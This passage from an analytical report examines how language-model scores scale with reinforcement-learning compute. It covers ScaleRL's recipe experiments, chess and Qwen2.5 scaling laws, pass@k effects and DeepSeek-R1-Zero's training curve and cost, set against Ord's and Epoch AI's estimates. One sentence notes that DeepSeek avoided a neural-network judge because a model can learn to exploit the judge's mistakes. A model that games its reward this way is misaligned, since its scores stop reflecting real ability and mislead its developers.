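| Scout | 71.0% | 1.65 | 4,242 | 16,100 |

To measure how much ceilings vary by chance, the team trained the standard recipe three times. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 1.5 points either way, so the team adopted a margin of error of 2 points. The 3.5-point gain from a larger batch or longer answers exceeds that margin, though three runs is a small sample and each larger setting was run only once.

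For the 8B model, the higher ceilings come with much slower progress. Both the larger batch and the longer answers need more than four times as much compute as the standard recipe to make 90% of their gain. On these fits, the larger batch overtakes the standard recipe only at about 57,000 GPU-hours if the starting score is 0, or at about 30,000 if it is 40%. A laboratory that compared the two for 10,000 GPU-hours would choose the worse one for a long run.

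The two curves also give a rough answer to Ord's question of how much ten times more compute raises scores when a company picks a suitable recipe for each budget. For any starting score from 0 to 40%, using 80,000 GPU-hours on the larger batch ends about 5 to 7.5 points higher than using 8,000 on the standard recipe. Staying with the standard recipe would add 6 points at best. Changing the batch size helps, but the gain is less than half of Ord's 15 or 16 points. This comparison starts from a run already near its ceiling, so it is weak evidence about the gains available earlier.

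Scout is the exception to the pattern of slow starts. It passed the 8B model's final score with a sixth of the RL compute and had the highest ceiling. That makes the starting model at least as important as the RL recipe. But the comparison leaves out pretraining, which costs more for a larger model, so the advantage would be smaller in a company's total costs.

The other big effects came from how the recipe handles small mismatches during training. In most of these experiments, 64 chips generated answers while 16 others updated the model, so the model had changed by the time an answer reached the training chips. Training corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the version that generated it. Extreme ratios can ruin a run, so every recipe limits them.

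DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, stops learning from a token once its ratio has moved too far in the direction that training is pushing it. CISPO, a method from the Chinese company MiniMax, caps the ratio but keeps learning from the token. In the first round of experiments, switching from DAPO to CISPO raised the ceiling by a large margin. Khatri and colleagues also found that DAPO was sensitive to its upper limit, with the fitted ceiling falling from 53% to 48% when they raised the limit from 0.26 to 0.27. CISPO gave about the same curve with limits of 4, 5 and 8.

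Numerical precision had a similar effect. The two groups of chips run different software, which can give slightly different probabilities even for identical models. Computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers (FP32) on both groups reduced the mismatch, and the fitted ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. That gain was more than twice the gain from the larger batch, and it required no additional training problems, extra parameters or longer answers.

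### Changes that mostly saved compute

Other choices mostly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. The clearest case was how work was scheduled across the chips. Usually, the model writes a large batch of answers, trains on it, and then writes the next. PipelineRL, which the team adopted, runs writing and training continuously and sends each update to the answer-writing chips immediately, even in the middle of an answer. Fewer chips sit idle, and the answers come from a more recent model. The ceiling was about the same, perhaps slightly higher, and the run approached it much sooner.

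Part of that gain appears only because the horizontal axis measures compute in GPU-hours, which include idle time, rather than in FLOP, the unit Shen and colleagues use. ScaleRL's advantage over other recipes therefore comes from both better learning and better scheduling.

How the team scaled rewards within a batch made almost no difference. Neither did the number of answers per problem, which they varied from 8 to 32 while adjusting the number of problems to keep the batch the same size. They describe those curves as essentially unchanged, yet the fitted B ranged from 1.92 to 2.44 across them, with ceilings from 58.5% to 61%. In these fits, a slightly lower ceiling tends to go with a steeper curve, so a 25% difference in B between two recipes can be meaningless. The team gives no error margin for B and says one is hard to estimate.

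The paper's summary lists the removal of easy problems as an efficiency change, but in the experiment it raised the ceiling. Some inconsistency like this is to be expected, because a second round of experiments showed that whether a change affects efficiency or the ceiling depends on the rest of the recipe.

### When every fix is already in place

In the second round, the team started from the full ScaleRL recipe and reversed one choice at a time, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Removing the precision fix barely lowered the ceiling, whereas a drop of about nine points would be expected if the fix added nine points by itself. Going back to DAPO didn't lower the ceiling noticeably either. All versions ended within the 2-point margin of one another and differed mainly in efficiency. With the ceilings set equal, B was 2.01 for the full recipe and 1.77 with DAPO.

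A likely explanation is that several of the fixes protect against the same problem. The first round tested precision on top of a DAPO-style recipe, where mismatched probabilities did the most harm. The precision fix alone raised that recipe's ceiling to 61%, the same as the full ScaleRL recipe's. CISPO also limits the damage from bad ratios, so the precision fix adds little to a recipe that already includes it.

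The first-round ceilings are also less reliable because those runs lasted only about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, beyond which the starting recipe became unstable. A 52% ceiling fitted to such a run partly reflects the recipe's approaching instability, so it is not a limit on what the 8B model could learn.

On Scout, however, the precision fix still helped within the full recipe. Khatri and colleagues therefore advise keeping changes that look redundant, since they may prevent a failure on another model. Their results suggest that a bad recipe can lower the ceiling by about ten points, while several good ones reach nearly the same ceiling at somewhat different speeds. Fixing a bad recipe can thus produce a large one-off gain, but there is no sign in the second round that such gains keep adding up.

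### Twice the slope of GRPO

Epoch AI's reply to Ord rests on a different comparison from the same study, which tested ScaleRL against four published recipes, including the GRPO recipe associated with DeepSeek. Epoch AI reads ScaleRL's slope as more than twice GRPO's when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. If OpenAI's RL improved as much after o3, a tenfold increase in RL compute would now add about 30 points in the middle of the range, closing the gap with inference compute.

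Epoch AI concedes that the experiments used much less compute than o1 and o3. The longest run would have taken roughly 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP if every answer had used its full 14,000 tokens, at 8 FLOP per token for each parameter. Ord's illustrative estimates set RL compute at 1% of a 10^25 FLOP pretraining run for o1 and 10% for o3, or 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. On those figures, ScaleRL's longest run used about a seventh of o1's RL compute and a seventieth of o3's. If the batch was 2,048 problems with 16 answers each, the run was 16 times larger, or about a fifth of o3's RL compute.

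The GRPO comparison covers an even smaller range, because the GRPO run became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. The cause seems to have been answers that hit the length limit before they were finished. When 10% to 15% of answers were cut off, performance typically fell and didn't recover. On the 8B model, ScaleRL kept the share of truncated answers below 5% for more than 90% of training. Some of the difference between the two recipes therefore comes from comparing a stable run with one that was becoming unstable. The comparison is useful for choosing a recipe but less informative about how two stable recipes differ.

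OpenAI's recipe also matters, but the company hasn't published it. Interconnects reports that employees of leading laboratories said in autumn 2025 that GRPO was far behind their own methods, and it agrees about plain GRPO. If OpenAI already had something better than GRPO when it trained o1 and o3, ScaleRL may only have brought public methods up to that level, in which case Ord's slope already includes the twofold improvement. But the remarks came a year after o1, so they don't settle what OpenAI was using in 2024.

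Even a true doubling of the slope would not carry over to the long rise on OpenAI's chart. ScaleRL's slope is high because its whole rise fits into a short range of compute. Its longest run goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain with about 13 times more compute. On an S-curve with Ord's B of 0.30, the same progress requires more than 2 million times more compute. ScaleRL's curve gives better returns for one or two tenfold increases, but the curve with B of 0.30 keeps rising long after ScaleRL's has levelled off. The o3 chart looks like the slower curve, with 62 points gained over four tenfold increases.

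A single ScaleRL run could not produce that chart, because 96% of its gain comes within two tenfold increases in compute. OpenAI may have repeatedly changed something else as it added compute, such as the problems, the answer length or the starting model. Each change would begin a new steep curve with a higher ceiling, and together the curves would look like one long, shallow climb. AIME's mixture of easy and hard questions could also flatten the curve. If OpenAI did make such changes, Ord's slope reflects how quickly a company finds new ways to raise the ceiling at least as much as it reflects the effect of RL compute.

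Epoch AI is therefore right that the slope depends on the recipe. The evidence doesn't support the further suggestion that laboratories now get twice Ord's return at the scale he was writing about. Supporting it would require curves from a modern recipe that stay steep over more than two tenfold increases in compute.

### From the training problems to AIME

All the fitted numbers so far describe held-out problems from the training collection, while Ord's come from AIME, so it matters whether the gains transfer. Khatri and colleagues removed problems that overlapped with the 2024 and 2025 exams from the worked examples they used before RL, then tested the models on the 2024 exam during training. The scores rose steadily with RL compute, and Scout did substantially better than the 8B model. Khatri and colleagues chart these results but don't fit a ceiling or a B to them, so the study gives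 no figure for the return on AIME per tenfold increase in RL compute to compare with Ord's.

With smaller batches, progress on outside tests stalled early while the score on held-out training problems continued to rise. Larger batches avoided this, and longer answers also did better on outside tests. A company that tracked only the held-out problems would have overestimated the benefit of its extra compute. Likewise, a high B on those problems doesn't guarantee a high slope on AIME.

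Cheng and colleagues measured gains on the exam itself, in smaller runs on a 14-billion-parameter model. Training on 48,000 mathematics problems gained about 13 points per tenfold increase in GPU-hours on the 2024 AIME and 9 on the 2025 one. Adding 5,000 programming problems, less than a tenth of the resulting mixture, raised these gains to 22 and 11. Scores started at about 14% and the best reached 46%. In that range, an S-curve with Ord's B of 0.30 gains roughly 11 to 17 points per tenfold increase, which is in the middle of these results. The results also show that a small change in the training data can change the return.

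When Cheng and colleagues extended both runs to nearly twice the compute, the forecasts were fairly accurate on mathematics tests but less accurate on programming and planning. The mixed run's scores levelled off on several tests, including AIME. ScaleRL's forecasts came from held-out problems that closely resemble the training set, the most favourable setting for such forecasts.

The same experiments show that an RL run's fitted ceiling isn't necessarily the model's limit. On the 2024 AIME, the two RL runs had fitted ceilings of 36% and 47%. When Cheng and colleagues trained the same starting model to imitate worked solutions from a larger one, it scored 63%. Interconnects makes a related complaint about ScaleRL's data, that models of this size can learn to solve most problems like those in Polaris-53K by imitation, so harder problems may be needed to see what RL can do with a stronger model.

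ScaleRL included one run on mathematics and programming together. The mathematics ceiling was 59.5%, within the error margin of the standard run's ceiling. The programming curve had a ceiling of 61.5% and a B of 1.09, so its gains were spread over a wider range of compute. A tenfold increase in compute centred on the midpoint brings 56% of the total gain, compared with 75% in the longest mathematics run. With the same model and recipe, the type of problem changed the steepness more than most of the algorithmic choices did.

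The study doesn't vary the amount of training data either, so it cannot separate the effect of more compute from the effect of repeating the same problems. If a run levels off after ten or twenty passes, the model may have learned all it can from those problems, even if the method could still improve it with new ones. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives some evidence that repetition is not a serious limit. In models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, when data were scarce, performance depended mainly on the total amount of training and much less on how many of the problems were new. But a problem that the model always or never solves gives no training signal, however often it is repeated. As the model improves, it always solves more of the problems in a fixed collection, and ScaleRL discards those. A laboratory with a steady supply of harder problems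 might see its curve flatten later.

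## Studies that vary model size, pretraining and training data

Most of the ScaleRL runs started from the same 8B model. The larger Scout did better, but the two models differ in size, design and pretraining, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. If the return to RL compute depends on the starting model, Ord's figure of 15 or 16 points per tenfold increase reflects the models OpenAI had in 2024 as much as RL itself.

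To measure how model size, pretraining and training data each affect RL scaling, researchers need many starting models that differ in one respect at a time, each with its own RL run. This would be very expensive at commercial scale, so the studies that attempt it use small models, a narrow task or both.

### Chess models with different amounts of pretraining

Shen and colleagues reproduced the whole training process on a small scale with chess. They pretrained models to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models to imitate worked analyses of chess puzzles, which list possible continuations in chess notation. In the RL stage, each model attempted puzzles and earned a reward only if every move of its solution was correct.

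The team pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on between 200 million and 52 billion tokens. It then did 36 RL runs, combining four of the sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters) with different amounts of pretraining. RL compute across these runs ranged from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP, which is four tenfold increases, the same number as the o3 chart covers.

Few of these runs levelled off, so Shen and colleagues described each one with a straight line. They found that pretraining predicted both the height of the line and its slope, and combined the two results in one law:

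R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log10 C − log10 C_ref)

N is the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the RL compute. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in games it has not seen. The function f gives the score at a reference amount of RL compute, 10^20 FLOP, and g gives how much the score rises with each tenfold increase in that compute.

The height of the curve depended mostly on the pretraining loss. The fitted relationship is f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 · e^(−12.85L), so lowering the loss by 0.05 nearly doubles the part of the score above 0.031. More RL didn't help the weakly pretrained models catch up. Ranking the models by loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them by score, with a rank correlation of 0.93 in absolute value at 10^16 FLOP of RL compute and 0.99 at 10^20.

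The slope rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. Shen and colleagues also allowed for model size:

g(N, T) = a + b · log10 T + c · log10 N

They refitted the law four times, leaving out one model size each time. Across these fits, a model trained on ten times as many games gains an extra 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points from every tenfold increase in RL compute (b), and a model with ten times as many parameters gains an extra 0.4 to 1.4 points (c).

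Better pretraining may steepen the lines largely by raising the ceiling rather than by speeding up learning. Only the ten 20-million-parameter runs were long enough to estimate a ceiling. Their ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for the better-pretrained models. If two such models started near zero and had the same B, the one with the 47% ceiling would have about four times the midpoint slope of the one with the 12% ceiling.

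### How much of the budget should go to RL

Shen and colleagues looked for the best way to split a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL by starting RL from many points along each model's pretraining. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% of total compute at small budgets to 32% at large ones. Their fitted law gives a similar trend across model sizes, with a share of about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model first becomes the best choice and 28% where the 680-million-parameter model does. A wide range of splits scores within half a point of the best, so the exact share matters little, but the whole range shifts toward more RL as budgets grow.

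At a 32% share, RL already uses nearly half as much compute as pretraining, and another tenfold increase in RL compute would roughly quadruple the total. This has nearly reached the point Ord describes, where RL can no longer be scaled up without adding greatly to total compute. Yet the best use of a larger compute budget was to increase RL's share, because pretraining also had diminishing returns. Ord's arithmetic still holds, but additional compute can remain more useful for RL than for pretraining even after that point.

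### Language models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

The largest range of sizes comes from *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, which used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team trained seven sizes with GRPO on about 50,000 mathematics problems, ran each configuration three times, and tested the models on 500 held-out problems. It fitted a power law to the error rate, which is the share of problems the model gets wrong:

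log(error rate) = −k(N) · log C + E(N)

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N0/N)

Here k is the learning efficiency, E is a constant for each model size, and K_max is the limit that k approaches as models get larger. For a model with N0 parameters, k is half of K_max. A tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the error rate by 10^(−k), so each such increase removes the same proportion of the remaining errors.

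For the base models, which had only been pretrained, the fit gave a K_max of 0.135 and an N0 of 13.1 billion. These values and the final scores determine how much each model gained over its last tenfold increase in compute. The last column gives the gain on an S-curve with Ord's B of 0.30 that ends at the same score:

| Parameters | Final score | Errors removed per tenfold | Points gained over the last tenfold | Points on Ord's curve |
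|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 7.0% | 1.1% | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 11.6% | 3.1% | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| 3 billion | 18.2% | 5.6% | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| 7 billion | 33.8% | 10.3% | 7.6 | 13.5 |
| 14 billion | 45.0% | 14.8% | 9.6 | 16.0 |
| 32 billion | 54.0% | 19.8% | 11.4 | 17.0 |
| 72 billion | 60.7% | 23.1% | 11.8 | 17.1 |

With the same recipe and problems, the gain from more RL compute ranges from 1 to 12 points depending on model size. Testing only the 1.5-billion-parameter model would suggest that RL barely scales.

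All seven models also gained less than they would on Ord's curve. The proportion rises with model size, from about a third of the curve's gain for the smallest model to about two thirds for the largest, but the gap in points is wider for the large models than for the small ones. Even a model with the maximum efficiency would have gained only about 14 points on the way to 60.7%. These results only weakly support Ord's low slope, because the training recipe was modest. It used plain GRPO, which did much worse than ScaleRL in the comparison Epoch AI cites, and it limited answers to 4,096 tokens, less than a third of ScaleRL's limit. The team also sorted the problems from easy to hard, so compute late in a run went to harder problems than compute early on.

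Efficiency rose by 37% from the 14- to the 32-billion-parameter model but by only 19% from the 32- to the 72-billion-parameter model. At equal compute, the 32-billion model was initially ahead of the 72-billion model because each training step takes less compute on a smaller model, so it could complete more steps. The evidence for the levelling-off in efficiency comes mainly from the two largest models, so the value of K_max is an extrapolation.

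The appendix fits an S-shaped curve with the same steepness for every model size but a separate total gain for each. The total gain was 7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 19 for 7 billion, 25 for 14 billion, 33 for 32 billion and 31 for 72 billion. As with chess, starting from a better model seems mostly to raise the total gain. These fits used only the first 30% of training, so the totals are rough.

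Properties of the starting model other than size also matter. The team repeated the experiment on versions of Meta's Llama 3 models that had already been trained to follow instructions. The same law fitted well, but its coefficients imply that a tenfold increase in RL compute removes about 16% of the 70-billion-parameter Llama's errors, compared with 21% for the equivalent 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

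### Repeating problems

The Qwen2.5 experiments also tested how often training problems can be reused. The team kept total training fixed and varied the number of different problems. Using each problem 25 times did not measurably reduce performance compared with using new problems. With 100 uses of each problem, the models overfitted, fitting the repeated problems at the expense of new ones.

ScaleRL's 10 to 20 passes are within the safe range. But a company that increases RL compute tenfold without finding new problems repeats each problem ten times as often, and could go from 10 passes to a harmful 100.

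The training problems also need to resemble the tasks the company cares about. Training on mathematics improved the Qwen2.5 models' scores on other mathematics tests, including AIME, but hardly changed their scores on programming or science. Some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore brought almost no gain, or a loss, on the tests outside mathematics, while mathematics scores rose steadily.

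### Relevant pretraining against more parameters

The chess and Qwen2.5 studies both find that larger models gain more from RL, though the effect is small in chess. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found no such effect in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and ran RL from intermediate checkpoints. Each run continued until the score stopped improving, so the results measure the total gain from RL rather than the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

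On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same tokens scored higher than the smaller model both before and after RL, but RL raised its score by no more than it raised the smaller model's. Adding 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning, to the smaller model's pretraining made its gain from RL substantially larger.

That was only 20% more text, which would raise the slope by about 0.14 points if the chess law applied, far too little to notice. The content of the extra text must have mattered more than its amount. The chess models were pretrained only on chess, so every additional token was relevant to the puzzles, and the token count was enough to predict the slope. For a general language model, the total token count probably predicts the slope poorly.

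Model size may have shown no effect because the larger model was undertrained for its size. It saw about 12 tokens per parameter, compared with 50 for the smaller one. Commercial developers usually give larger models more data, so the Qwen2.5 results are probably closer to what they would see.

RL also helped after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, raising the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from about 2% to 18%. However, some runs from such early models did not improve, and Bansal and colleagues left these out of the reported scores.

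### One training run on two base models

Cheng and colleagues used RL to train two models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma 3 12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Each model trained for 200 steps, generating 16 answers to each of 512 problems per step. Qwen3 rose from 14% to 33% on the 2024 AIME, while Gemma rose from 26% to 28%. RL multiplied Qwen3's odds of success by 3.0 and Gemma's by 1.1, so Gemma's higher starting score doesn't explain its smaller gain. Gemma had already gone through further training after pretraining, which may have used up some of the improvement that RL could provide. In that case, the gain from an RL run depends on earlier training that the compute axis of an RL scaling curve doesn't include.

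The return varied almost as widely between tests. Besides its gains on AIME, the Qwen3 run on mathematics gained, per tenfold increase in GPU-hours, 6.4 points on MATH500 (a selection of competition problems), 10.5 on the planning test ACPBench and 2.9 on the programming test LiveCodeBench. The run that added 5,000 programming problems gained 7.0, 12.9 and 4.5 on the same tests. The model already solved 76% of MATH500 before RL, which left less room for improvement on that test. But it started at only 29% on LiveCodeBench, so a high starting score doesn't explain the low return there.

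These slopes come from the first 200 steps. Cheng and colleagues also extended both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run began to level off on MATH500, AIME and ACPBench. Programming and planning scores were harder to predict.

The evidence that a steep slope can fade within one doubling of compute is stronger than the evidence that a straight line can continue. For the mathematics run, the straight line fitted against training steps predicts a score of 38% on the 2024 AIME at step 350, and the S-curve predicts 36%, so the test could hardly tell the two apart. For the mixed run, the predictions are 55% and 46%, and the scores followed the lower one. The mixed run also had the higher return on AIME in the first 200 steps, and extrapolating that trend would have overestimated later scores the most.

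### One attempt or many

All these returns are measured by problems solved in a single attempt. Shen and colleagues also measured pass@16, the share of puzzles that a model solves in at least one of 16 attempts. It rose for the 20-million-parameter model. For the larger models it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly, even as their single-attempt scores improved. Spending the same compute on further pretraining instead of RL often raised pass@16 by a larger amount.

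The team traced this to how RL changed the probability of each move. On easy puzzles, it mostly made the model more likely to play a correct move that it already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, which makes new puzzles solvable. It also sometimes strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured, which makes other puzzles even less likely to be solved. Pass@16 can therefore stay flat while results on many individual puzzles change.

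More RL on the larger chess models would have added almost nothing for anyone who can check 16 answers and keep a correct one. This is an extreme case of the low return Ord describes, and it doesn't hold generally. In the mathematics run of Cheng and colleagues, RL raised Qwen3's pass@16 on the 2024 AIME from 51% to 67%. The original model did better only with 1,024 attempts, solving 90% of the problems against 83% after RL. On BoxNet, a puzzle task that the original model rarely solved, RL raised the score with 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

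Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning causes the narrowing. When they applied RL directly to a pretrained model, its GSM8K scores rose with both one attempt and 32. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, RL raised its single-attempt score but lowered its 32-attempt score. All the chess models went through fine-tuning before RL, which may partly explain their flat pass@16. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Cheng and colleagues applied RL to Qwen3 without fine-tuning it first and its AIME score at 1,024 attempts still fell.

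### Settings that change with the budget

Most of these studies keep the same recipe as compute grows, which can make RL look worse than it would for a company that adjusts the recipe to its budget. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how one setting, the number of answers per problem, should change with compute. The study used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and varied the number of answers from 8 to 2,048.

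With few answers per problem, scores rose quickly and then levelled off, while with more answers they rose more slowly but for longer. The best number of answers therefore grew with the compute budget, and using it kept scores rising at budgets where runs with few answers had levelled off. On one model and problem set, the best number stopped growing at 512, and raising it to 2,048 gave no further improvement even at the highest budgets. ScaleRL found that the number of answers had almost no effect, but it tried only 8 to 32 and kept the total batch size fixed, so the results don't conflict.

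The limit depended on the model, the number of problems and their difficulty. It came earlier on hard problems, which the base model solved in at most 6% of attempts, than on easy ones. Hard problems also needed a different training recipe, because two standard penalties that stabilised training on easy problems destabilised it on hard ones. *IsoCompute Playbook* concludes that how RL scales depends on both total compute and the match between model and problems.

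There are similar reasons for caution outside language models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* trained agents on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The agents' skill rating followed a predictable trend, unlike their average game score. In Craftax, the best model size didn't grow steadily with compute, and at some budgets the trend reversed. The study cites this result as a reason not to expect a scaling law for every RL environment, though it found laws that predicted well in both games.

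### From small models to frontier systems

To test their law, Shen and colleagues removed all runs of one model size, refitted the law to the rest and predicted the missing scores. The typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the largest, which has 680 million parameters. Only the test on the largest model required extrapolating beyond the sizes used in the fit, and that model was only 3.4 times the size of the next largest. The largest total budget they considered, 10^21 FLOP, is a ten-thousandth of the pretraining compute that Ord assumes for o1.

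Extra pretraining data also helps more in chess than in ordinary text. In the pretraining fits, ten times more tokens cut the part of the loss caused by limited data by a factor of 4.8 in chess but only 1.9 in ordinary text. If better pretraining makes RL more effective, each extra token should improve RL less for a language model than it did for the chess models.

The direction of the effect seems to carry over. Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, and ran RL from 14 checkpoints taken between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Again, longer pretraining gave higher scores at a given amount of RL compute, and the slope grew almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. All 14 checkpoints came from one pretraining run of one model, so the result supports the pattern but doesn't show how strong it is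 at other model sizes.

The slope on OpenAI's charts, which Ord uses in his argument, therefore depends partly on the base models behind them. The return on RL compute could be higher today, since companies have had two years to improve their base models. But the chess results suggest that the return rises slowly with more pretraining data. At 1.9 extra points for each tenfold increase in pretraining data, closing the roughly 15-point gap between RL and inference would take about eight such increases, or 100 million times more data. Even if that rate is several times too low for language models, better pretraining alone is unlikely to have closed the gap.

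## DeepSeek-R1's published training curves

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the first training curve from a large RL run on a frontier-size model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, both trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base. This base model is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token, more than twice as many as Scout does, the largest model in the ScaleRL experiments.

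Only R1-Zero's curve isolates the effect of RL, because DeepSeek applied RL directly to the base model without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand worked solutions, some of them based on R1-Zero's answers, and ran RL until performance had nearly levelled off. It then used that model to write about 600,000 reasoning examples, fine-tuned the base model again on those and 200,000 other examples, and finished with more RL. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, but that score reflects all of these stages, so it is weak evidence of the return on RL compute alone.

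R1-Zero's reported final score depends on the version of the report. The January 2025 preprint gives 71.0% on the 2024 AIME. The September 2025 *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gives 77.9%, and DeepSeek later revised the preprint to match. The GPQA Diamond score also rose, from 73.3% to 75.8%. With majority voting, which takes the most common of many answers, both versions give 86.7% on AIME, or 26 of the 30 problems.

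### The run from start to finish

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. At each step it generated 16 answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of 5.3 million answers. The *Nature* supplement lists about 80,000 reasoning problems: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. R1-Zero therefore trained on each problem only a few times, whereas ScaleRL's longer runs made ten or more passes through their problems. Fixed rules checked whether each answer was correct and in the required format. DeepSeek did not use a neural network as the judge, because a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes during a long run.

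During RL, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its average answer grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The score climbed steadily apart from a jump after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit on answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Answer length jumped at the same point.

This jump probably explains why the two published scores differ. If the preprint's 71.0% dates from just before the change, the last fifth of the steps added 7 points. Some or all of that gain may have come from letting the model reason at greater length. The gain also seems to have come on problems the model could already solve some of the time, since the majority-vote score is the same in both versions. Later training would then have made single answers more reliable without increasing the number of problems that majority voting could solve.

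The supplement also reports how often the model wrote the word "wait", which tends to come before it rechecks its work. The word was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek interprets this as the model learning different kinds of reflection at different stages. But the last increase came at about the same time as the higher length limit, which may partly explain it.

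### The cost in GPU-hours and in FLOP

DeepSeek used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours:

512 × 198 = 101,376 GPU-hours

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts pretraining of the base model at 2,664,000 GPU-hours on the same type of chip. The RL run used 3.8% of that amount. Khatri and colleagues get 3.75% because they round the run down to 100,000 GPU-hours. R1's own training took another 41,000 GPU-hours and the fine-tuning data took 5,000, bringing the total to 147,000, or 5.5% of pretraining. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same total and gives the share as about 5%.

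The 20% estimate that Epoch AI relayed for DeepSeek-R1 therefore looks much too high. Epoch AI was counting arithmetic operations, not GPU-hours, but that difference doesn't explain the gap. For 5.5% of the GPU-hours to supply 20% of the operations, each chip would have to do almost four times as much arithmetic per hour in RL as in pretraining. In practice chips do less during RL, because generating text one token at a time leaves much of their capacity unused.

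A rough count in FLOP gives RL an even smaller share. If R1-Zero's answers averaged 10,000 tokens, its 5.3 million answers took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, at Shen and colleagues' rate of 10 FLOP per token for each active parameter. That average is probably too high, because answers were only a few hundred tokens long when the run began. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, at the usual 6 FLOP per token for each active parameter. On these figures, RL used only about 0.6% as much compute as pretraining, close to the 1% that Ord assumed for o1. In absolute terms, it used about a fifth of the RL compute he assumed for that model.

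Because RL used 3.8% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, rather than 20%, DeepSeek could have scaled it further before total training compute rose much. Increasing RL compute tenfold would have raised the total by only a third, and RL could have grown 26-fold before it used as many GPU-hours as pretraining.

### Estimating the return per tenfold

R1-Zero gained 62.3 points during training. The gain per tenfold increase in training depends heavily on which step counts as the start, because the score before training belongs at step zero, which a logarithmic axis can't show.

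DeepSeek's procedure suggests step 16 as one reasonable place to put the score of 15.6%. In a parallel run with the same batch size on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them across 16 training steps. If R1-Zero was trained the same way, the untrained model wrote all the answers for the first 16 steps. The table places the score at step 1, step 16 or step 100.

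Later steps also cost more, because the model wrote longer answers. The third column makes a rough correction by assuming that answers grew tenfold at a steady rate over the run and that each step's cost was proportional to their length. The last column makes the same correction but ends at 71.0% and step 8,200, leaving out the jump:

| Step given the 15.6% score | Points per tenfold in steps | Points per tenfold in compute | Points per tenfold in compute, without the jump |
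|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| 16 | 22.1 | 17.5 | 16.5 |
| 100 | 30.9 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

The choice of starting step matters much more than the other assumptions. If answers grew twentyfold instead of tenfold, the middle estimate would fall only from 17.5 to 16.3.

Ord's figure of about 16 points comes from other parts of the scoring range. On an S-curve with his B of 0.30, going from 15.6% to 77.9% takes about 18,000 times more compute, an average gain of 14.6 points for each tenfold increase in compute. With his inference slope, the average over the same range would be 29.3 points. R1-Zero's range of 13 to 23 points includes the RL average of 14.6 but is below the inference average of 29.3. R1-Zero would have reached 29.3 only if its score had stayed at 15.6% for about the first 370 steps, which is implausible because the run improved steadily.

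This supports Ord's slope, since it comes from another company's model and a run with published settings, but it is too imprecise to confirm his factor of two. If the true return is 13 points, RL did slightly worse than he estimated, and if it is 23, RL's slope was more than three quarters of the inference slope. The calculation also uses only the two ends of the curve, so the return could have been much higher in the middle of the run.

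R1-Zero also has no matching inference curve. The closest substitute is majority voting over 64 answers per problem, which raised the score from 71.0% to 86.7% in the preprint. Starting from 71.0%, 64 times more compute would raise the score to about 97% on Ord's inference slope and about 90% on his RL slope, so voting did worse than both. His figure of 30 points per tenfold increase in inference compute therefore applies at best to longer reasoning, not to every way of using inference compute.

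The gain from more RL training also depends on the test. The supplement shows accuracy during the same run for MATH problems at five levels of difficulty. Levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while level 4 rose from about 78% to 95% and level 5 from about 55% to 90%. If the starting scores are placed at step 16, accuracy rose by about 5 points per tenfold increase in training steps on level 4 and 10 on level 5, compared with 17.5 on AIME. Easy problems levelled off while hard ones were still improving, and a similar spread among AIME problems may make AIME curves look shallow.

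### Large gains for a small share of compute

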